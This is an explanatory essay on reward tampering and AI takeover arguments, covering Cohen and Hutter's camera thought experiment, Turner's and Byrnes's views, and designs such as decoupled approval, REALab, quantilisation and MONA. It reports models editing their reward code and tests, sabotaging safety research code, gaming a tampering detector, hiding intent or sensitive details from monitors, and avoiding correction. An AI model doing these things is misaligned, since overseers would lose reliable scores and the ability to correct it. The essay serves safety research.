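Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article for The Conversation. Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The agent has to work out what its rewards depend on. They have always matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera, so both explanations fit its experience.

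The agent can test whether its reward matches the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4, and it gets a reward of 1. This rules out the explanation that rewards always match the box, but not the one that they match what the camera sees. No other test would rule out the camera explanation either, because the system is built so that the reward is whatever number the camera sees.

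When the rater is a person, the rater's satisfaction corresponds to the box, and the channel that carries the reward corresponds to the camera. The agent may suppose that its task is to satisfy the rater, or that its task is to get high numbers into a certain part of a computer's memory. People intend the first, but if the agent changes the number in memory, it gets evidence for the second.

An agent that concludes its reward depends on the camera's input will want the camera to record a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter, like Bostrom, think the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from people, asteroids and cosmic rays. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave no energy for us to survive on.

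That conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen has also discussed separately, including cases where some of them may fail:

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It may be able to do so without caring where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | A very cautious design might never run a risky test |
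| It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that the signal is the goal | An agent that has known only chess may find "win at chess" a much simpler idea |
| Testing the two ideas costs little | A test is expensive for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes |
| An agent with enough possible actions can probably do whatever theory doesn't rule out | Physical confinement may leave it too few actions |
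| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one in any contest it can win | People may never build an agent that advanced |

The fifth and sixth assumptions matter most for whether the agent could take over, and the others for whether it would try. The third is hard to assess because nobody knows which ideas are simple for a large neural network. A system that works in the real world will have information about cameras, memory and data centres, so the reason for exempting a chess-playing agent wouldn't apply to it. But most of the dispute has been about a claim that Cohen and colleagues take the first assumption to include, that a capable agent will try to get reward.

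### Whether training makes reward the aim

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is usually not what a trained system aims at. In many common methods, training changes the policy roughly like this:

change = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward is a multiplier in this formula. It strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and the policy need not receive it as an input or represent it at all. Despite its name, the reward works more as a way of shaping the system than as something the system wants.

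Turner illustrates this with a robot whose trainer presses a button when the robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments are about trash, so training strengthens them. Suppose the robot later learns how the button works. It could press the button itself, but this would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and it would then put away less trash. Pressing the button is therefore a bad idea by the values the robot has at that point. Similarly, someone can know that a drug would feel wonderful and refuse it because they don't want to become someone who lives for it.

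One objection is that the robot may press the button by accident before it has any such values, and training would then strengthen button pressing. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do.

If he is right, the theorems about AIXI and its relatives remain true, but they apply to agents that maximise reward by definition. A trained policy instead does whatever training happened to strengthen.

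Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. For example, a system might get 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must use the first attempts to learn what earns points and then do more of that. Cohen doesn't think it matters whether the system pursues points for their own sake or for some deeper reason, because it behaves like a reward maximiser either way.

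This reply doesn't fully support Cohen's argument, because a system can learn to find out what a game rewards without learning to edit the score in memory. But the reply does weaken Turner's case as it applies to the systems that developers now want, which have to handle unfamiliar tasks and often get information about how those tasks are scored. Training on such tasks with that information strengthens computations about scoring as well as about the task.

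Even if Turner is right, the channel may still need protection. Quintin Pope, who shares much of his view, has said that a system would probably want control over the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. For example, a robot devoted to trash could disable the button so that people couldn't train it to care about something else.

### Securing a reward button

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learns like a brain might behave, described conditions under which a system would want people to press its reward button. The press has to be easy to notice and reliably come just before the reward, so that the learning process connects the two. The system has to keep learning after deployment, and its designers have to remove other drives that might compete. Byrnes compares the resulting desire to addiction and expects a few presses to be enough to create it.

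If the system at first mistakenly wants any red button pressed, it will soon learn that pressing the others doesn't bring the reward it expected. Byrnes distinguishes wanting the press from wanting reward itself, just as wanting to eat differs from wanting the brain signal that eating causes. He attributes part of his disagreement with Turner to the different methods they were considering. Turner was mostly thinking of training that adjusts a policy directly, while Byrnes has in mind a system that plans with a model of the world and learns how much it values the outcomes it predicts.

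A designer could then offer to press the button in exchange for work. For instance, the designer might promise to press it in a year if lawyers and accountants confirm that the system has earned a large sum legally. The delay would give the police or the public time to discover anything underhand. The designer wouldn't need to understand how the system did the work.

Byrnes nonetheless calls this a terrible plan. It works only while the system can't seize the button, manipulate the person who presses it or send copies of itself elsewhere to gather power. Asking two copies to criticise each other's proposals may not help for long, because both would gain from controlling the buttons.

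Better security can postpone the failure. Bostrom suggested rewarding a system with secret cryptographic codes that it couldn't guess, and Byrnes considers requiring several people to approve each reward. If each of five people has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, requiring three of them to approve reduces the chance of a forged reward from 5% to about 0.1%. But if all five use the same software, a single flaw could compromise everyone. The codes also don't protect against threats. Byrnes thinks these measures are only slightly better than a button on a wall.

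A designer could also hide the button. In one version, people pause the system after it sends an email, score the email, and resume the system with the reward already applied. The system never sees the button pressed, so it may come to value sending good emails instead of button presses, much as Turner would hope. Byrnes expects trouble even with the button hidden, because people reward what looks good to them, and the system may learn to value seeming to do the task and not getting caught.

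### What tampering with automatic scorers shows

The evidence from language models comes mostly from tests in which a program gives the score. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, beginning with political flattery and ending with altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit a mock version of the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 attempts.

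In an earlier experiment, a model cheated in about one attempt in 700 after training designed to encourage cheating. Later models have cheated far more often without such training, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 on research engineering tasks and found cheating in 39 of 128 attempts. In one case, the model was asked to make a program faster and tampered with the timer. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in less than 1% of attempts. One likely reason is that the model could read the scoring code for the research engineering tasks.

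In late 2025, Anthropic published a study based on real coding tasks used to train its models. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to end a test program early with a code that signalled success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

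The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This is hard to explain if training simply makes the model aim for reward, because the rewards were the same with and without the instruction. It fits Turner's account better, since training seems to have strengthened "cheat when that is allowed" with the instruction and something closer to "be the kind of system that cheats" without it. Both versions still attacked the scorer, so the instruction did not protect the reward channel itself.

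In August 2026, METR reported that agents which broke into outside systems during a security test seemed mainly interested in how the test would score them. This is what one would expect from Cohen's reply to Turner. The finding doesn't show whether the agents wanted a high score for its own sake, and none of these studies shows a system taking lasting control of its reward and defending that control.

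Automatic scorers are unusually easy to exploit. They often run on the same computer where the system does its work, respond to a trick the same way every time, and allow a very large number of attempts. If a system stumbles on a working trick once in 100,000 attempts, it should find one about ten times in a million automatically scored attempts, and training can reinforce the trick each time. If people score only 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the system never finds one. People can also notice that something is odd and change how they judge.

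Manual reward loses much of this advantage once the person has pressed the button. The database that stores the judgments, the reward model and the code that applies the reward are all programs, and the reward model produces most of the scores. Later systems also needn't discover tampering by chance, because their training data describes it. Denison and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on easier tasks could go on to tamper with its own reward code. A system that learned to cheat on automatically scored coding tasks could likewise tamper with a channel that carries human judgments.

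A rising reward won't reveal tampering. Reading the system's written reasoning can help, but OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without saying so. For a more direct check, raters can keep their own record of what they entered, on paper or on a machine the system can't reach, and compare it with the rewards that arrived. In the city, officials could ask a random sample of citizens whether they sent the preferences stored under their names.

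Raters can also agree in secret to give a thumbs down at randomly chosen steps, whatever the system does. This exposes anyone who controls the channel and reports only thumbs up. If raters choose 1% of steps, the chance that 500 steps contain none is below 1%. The false verdicts add a little noise to training, but they don't favour any behaviour because they don't depend on what the system did. The check can still miss a system that lets most judgments through and changes only a few that matter, so raters should compare every record for the most serious decisions.

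## Training designs that give less reason to corrupt the signal

Checks on the channel can catch tampering, but a system that gains from tampering still has an incentive to evade them. Designers can also change the training so that a system gains little or nothing by influencing its raters or altering their scores.

### Asking about one action while taking another

In ordinary training, the score for an action arrives after the action has taken effect, so an action that tampers with the channel can raise its own score. Suppose the true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 5 to any score reported afterwards. The system receives 1 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

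One remedy is to describe each action to a person and wait for the score before taking it. The person can then honestly score a proposal to tamper as 0, because nothing has interfered with the score yet. But the person would have to keep up with every step. Uesato and colleagues get a similar effect without the wait, using a method called decoupled approval. At each step, it draws two actions independently from the policy. The system takes one, and the rater judges the other. Training then makes the judged action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

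If the system works half the time and tampers half the time, the reported scores are:

| Action taken | Question about working | Question about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Working now comes out ahead by 1, which is the true difference. Tampering still inflates the scores, but it inflates the answers to both questions equally:

average reported score = true approval + 5 × chance of tampering

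A system that tampers 90% of the time would get averages of 5.5 and 4.5, and training would still push it towards working. Uesato and colleagues prove that one version of their method changes the policy, on average, exactly as uncorrupted approval would. The rater doesn't have to recognise or punish tampering, which matters because raters will miss some forms of it.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every answer by the same amount. That assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the question is about those same actions. Suppose tampering adds 5 to answers about tampering and nothing to answers about working. With the even split above, answers about tampering average 2.5 and answers about working average 1. The average for tampering is 5 times the fraction of the time the system tampers, so training favours tampering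 once that fraction exceeds 20%. If tampering adds 500 instead of 5, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

A robot that threatens its owner until the owner approves of threats is self-aggrandising in this sense. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work while such actions are rare, but they haven't proved it. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards implies that no method can cope with every kind of corruption. For example, if tampering replaces every score with the same number, the scores contain no information.

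### Tests with feedback the system can pick up and carry

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world for studying tampering in practice. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the system can push or carry like any other object. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

Uesato and colleagues used this world for a task in which the system collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. They counted an attempt as tampering if the number read from the blocks ever differed from the number written to them by more than 10. The main results were:

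| Training signal | Attempts with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The system in the last row is the benchmark because it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. It still disturbed them in 6% of attempts, so the decoupled system was probably moving them only by accident. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

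Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary reward with approval, before decoupling was added. A system that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to walk over to the blocks so that it can move them later. The system trained this way collected apples and grabbed the blocks only when its route happened to pass them, and decoupling removed its reason to grab them even then.

The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector, a neural network, had caught all the tampering by a system outside its training data. But the system that trained against it learned to shift each block slightly in turn, and in 46% of attempts it tampered without setting off the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system. That check is far more trustworthy if the system has never trained against the same detector.

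In these tests, a program supplied the approval for about 100 million steps. People may find decoupled questions harder than ordinary ones, because they have to imagine the results of an action the system didn't take.

The blocks were also separate from the task. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering is harder to avoid when a system has to deal with the source of its feedback to do its job. A system that advises people or governs a city can't avoid its raters the way a robot moving crates can avoid its supervisor, because its raters are the people it serves.

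### Judging plans by the present reward model

AIgov, the imagined city government that approves its own decisions, gains from corrupting its reward model because the corrupted model will score what it does next. A designer can remove that gain by changing which model scores the plan:

ordinary planning: score each future situation with the reward model in use at that time

present-reward planning: score each future situation with the reward model in use now

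Suppose AIgov considers rewriting its reward model to give the maximum score for everything. Under present-reward planning, AIgov uses its current reward model to score the city that would result. That city would have leaking pipes and closed schools, so the plan gets a low score.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and show that it has an awkward consequence. In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user will correct the reward function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles.

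An ordinary reward maximiser changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. A present-reward planner leaves that function alone, but it may also avoid the user, who could correct it. It predicts that after the correction it would clear away the rocks to make room for diamonds, which would be a loss under its present function. The feature that keeps the agent from tampering with its reward function also gives it a reason to prevent people from correcting a mistaken one.

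Everitt and colleagues describe a version without this problem. The agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its future actions, even though people may change it. The agent therefore predicts the same result with or without a correction, so it has no reason to seek or avoid one. In the example, it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

This version won't defend its reward function against accidents or outsiders either. It also fails to plan for corrections it could have foreseen. For example, a city system of this kind might dig up a street for a tram on Monday even though the council is due to vote against trams on Tuesday.

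Both versions also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. If other parties can inspect the function, an agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Present-reward planning also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the reward function's inputs. If the function scores camera images, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bill Hibbard to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that taped up the pictures would know that there were no diamonds behind them, so the pictures would not raise its reward. But the reward function would have to read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent could exploit any misreading. These results concern idealised planners, and Everitt and colleagues leave tests on practical learning systems to later work.

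### Treating feedback as evidence

Dewey's proposed system, which uses rewards as evidence of its goal, is a value learner. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed a version now known as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function but only the person knows it. The machine has to learn it from what the person does.

This can give a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot can take an action worth 10 if its owner wants it and −10 if not, and the robot is 60% sure that the owner does. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 6, because the robot then avoids acting when the owner doesn't want it to. The robot has the same reason to let the owner switch it off.

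The willingness depends on how reliable the robot thinks the owner is. If the owner answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

6 − 10e

so the robot does better to ignore the owner once e is above 40%. A robot that is 95% sure will ask only if e is below 5%. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, but dangerous if it has learned the wrong thing.

A wrong model of the rater can produce that confidence. Suppose the designer tells a system that each rating is independently right 90% of the time, but one question misleads people and only 30 of its 100 ratings are right. The wrong ratings outnumber the right ones by 40, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 9⁴⁰, or about 10³⁸. The system will then treat almost any later correction as a rater's mistake. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in such a model can lead a value learner to disregard an instruction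 to shut down.

More data can't correct a wrong model of the rater, because the system never observes the true reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual model, in which people more often choose what they value more, doesn't describe feedback that the system has tampered with. The system could therefore treat forced approval as genuine.

Even with a correct model, a value learner has a reason to seek more information, and might interrogate people to get it. Making the learning process uninfluenceable prevents the system from steering what it will learn, but not from speeding up the learning by unpleasant means. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining a value learner with the planner that ignores corrections. The system would learn about people's values but have no reason to stop them from replacing a faulty learning process.

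### Limiting how hard the system optimises

The designs so far try to keep the system from benefiting by tampering. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead accepts that some corrupt actions will score well and limits how strongly the system favours high scores. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a competent employee might take. The system ranks them by predicted reward and chooses at random from the top fraction, q, of the ranking.

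Suppose 1% of ordinary actions are corrupt and q is 10%. At worst, every corrupt action ranks in the top tenth, where they make up 10% of the choices. In general,

share of corrupt choices ≤ share of corrupt ordinary actions / q

A maximiser would always choose a corrupt action if one had the highest score, whereas the quantiliser does so at most one time in ten, even if nobody can tell which actions are corrupt.

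However, it also passes up the best actions. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from the top 1% raises this average to about 2.67, but the bound is then 100%, which offers no protection.

The risk also adds up over many decisions. With 20 independent choices, the chance of at least one corrupt action could reach 88%, compared with 18% for ordinary behaviour. That may be tolerable if people can undo each mistake, but not if a single action could give the system lasting control of its reward. The designer must also know that ordinary actions are rarely corrupt, which is hard to establish for a system with powers no employee has had.

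The penalty that keeps a language model near its starting version is a softer limit of the same kind. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable agent needs some such limit whenever it pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They imagine an agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

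An agent that acted at random would do little damage in that job, because even getting a change to the code accepted takes skill. The danger comes from skilled pursuit of a slightly wrong objective. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about the true reward the objective must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ D / attainability

Attainability is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would lead to about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The designer then needs at least 4 million bits if attainability is one in a million, and at least 4 billion if it is one in a billion. A comparison between two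 answers supplies at most one bit.

Intuitively, the designer has to identify so many good outcomes that the agent can probably reach one of them, because any single outcome may turn out to be impossible. But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to infer the value of any other. People's values don't fit that assumption, since someone who objects to one deadly blackout will object to nearly all of them.

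Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes with equal value, and argue that a cluster may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. This is doubtful for broad clusters. In most of the environments it might face, an agent could surely keep the power on without hurting anyone, which would make the lower limit small. The information also needn't all come from ratings, since a model trained on a lot of text has had many other chances to learn what people want.

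They also prove that even a reward with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The proof shows that a suitable reward and a safe strength of optimisation exist, but it gives the designer no practical way to find them.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

The theorem covers objectives that score outcomes. A designer can avoid such objectives by training a system on approval of its actions instead. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this approach for language-model agents in 2025 and called it MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). For each step, the agent receives an immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of where the step is likely to lead. Later events don't change the reward for an earlier step.

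In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it when the program passed, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the tests were scored when the model wrote them, so it gained nothing from making them easy. In another experiment, a model had to review loan applications without passing on sensitive details to the step that made the decision. Ordinary training used biased scores for the decisions, so the model learned to hide those details in innocent-looking wording.

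The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. An agent trained with MONA didn't, because blocking the camera brought more reward only later.

MONA prevented these tricks without anyone having to detect them, but it works only on tricks that take several steps. If a single action tampers with a score and also benefits from it, a short horizon doesn't help, as the systems that grabbed the blocks in REALab showed. A language model's "action" can be a whole program or a long report, so a trick can easily fit within one step.

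The overseer also has to give approval without waiting for the results. If people approve an early step because the project later looked successful, the system can again gain by making it look successful.

The drawback is that a system can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. An overseer with the same opinion would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. In the MONA experiments, most of the lost reward had come from cheating, so the loss was intended. On a real task, a designer may not be able to tell whether a drop in measured reward means less cheating or less skill.

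### Letting users tune a reward built from measurements

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want future agents to learn mostly from their own experience and surpass human abilities. Human ratings of each action would limit such agents, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward built from measured results, with a neural network choosing and combining the measurements to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for someone learning Spanish.

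The user would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the network. A small amount of human feedback at the top level would therefore direct a large amount of independent learning. Silver has said in a podcast interview that a system told to make paperclips would detect when it began to cause distress and would then change its mix of measurements. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton also expect slow real-world processes, such as medical studies, to hold back reckless progress.

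In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes objects that a capable agent could exploit each of these measurements. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise, or bribe whoever marks the Spanish exam. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example of an AI that manages an economy and finds ways to influence how surveys measure unemployment.

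Byrnes argues that user feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could also force people to express satisfaction, or alter them so that they do. He compares the set of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit", because a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help if every one is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it.

Silver's reply to the paperclip problem also depends on the correction arriving in time. Developers now train a system, watch what it does, and, if they don't like the result, switch it off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while, then fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it.

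He supports his claim about the snake pit with examples instead of a proof, and applies it to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He thinks the kindness of today's language models is some evidence in their favour, because they inherit much of their behaviour from human writing. Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful about updating the reward while the system acts, which their theorem doesn't cover. They list it among the ways to reduce the risk, but they leave open when it would work.

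Silver and Sutton's proposal depends largely on the agent letting people update its reward, but includes nothing to ensure that it will. A designer could add a planner that plans without considering future corrections to the reward, which would remove one reason to resist them. But the agent could still falsify the measurements that make up its current reward.

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, and he thinks MONA is too limiting. Unlike them, he considers this bad news.

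### Comparing the designs

| Design | Protection of the rater | Protection of the channel | Long-term reach | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Good if influence shifts all answers equally | Good on the same condition | As far as the rater can foresee | Small in REALab |
| Present-reward planning that ignores corrections | No gain from changing future ratings | No gain from changing the reward model, but its inputs are exposed | Long | Poor preparation for corrections |
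| Feedback as evidence | Only as good as the model of the rater | Only as good as the model of the channel | Long | Heavy computation, and possible refusal of valid corrections |
| Quantilisation | Limits how often harm occurs | Limits how often harm occurs | As far as ordinary plans reach | Gives up the best plans |
| MONA | Good against influence over several steps | Good against tampering over several steps | As far as the overseer can foresee | Gives up strategies the overseer doesn't understand |
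| User-tuned measurements | None | None | Long | Little |

Decoupled approval and MONA have the best experimental support, and a designer can use them together. MONA removes the reason to prepare for tampering, and decoupling removes much of the reason to tamper when the opportunity already exists. But both rely on people to judge where an action will lead, and people's forecasts are weakest for consequences that take years to appear. Letting a system plan further ahead than its raters requires either a reward that is already nearly right or an accurate account of how people make mistakes.

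Developers can test any of these designs by giving the system an easy opportunity to tamper, as in REALab, and comparing it with a system whose reward is out of reach. If the first system disturbs the channel more often, the design still gives it a reason to. The test should use actions as large as those the system will take in real use, because a design that prevents tampering in small steps may allow it in one large step.
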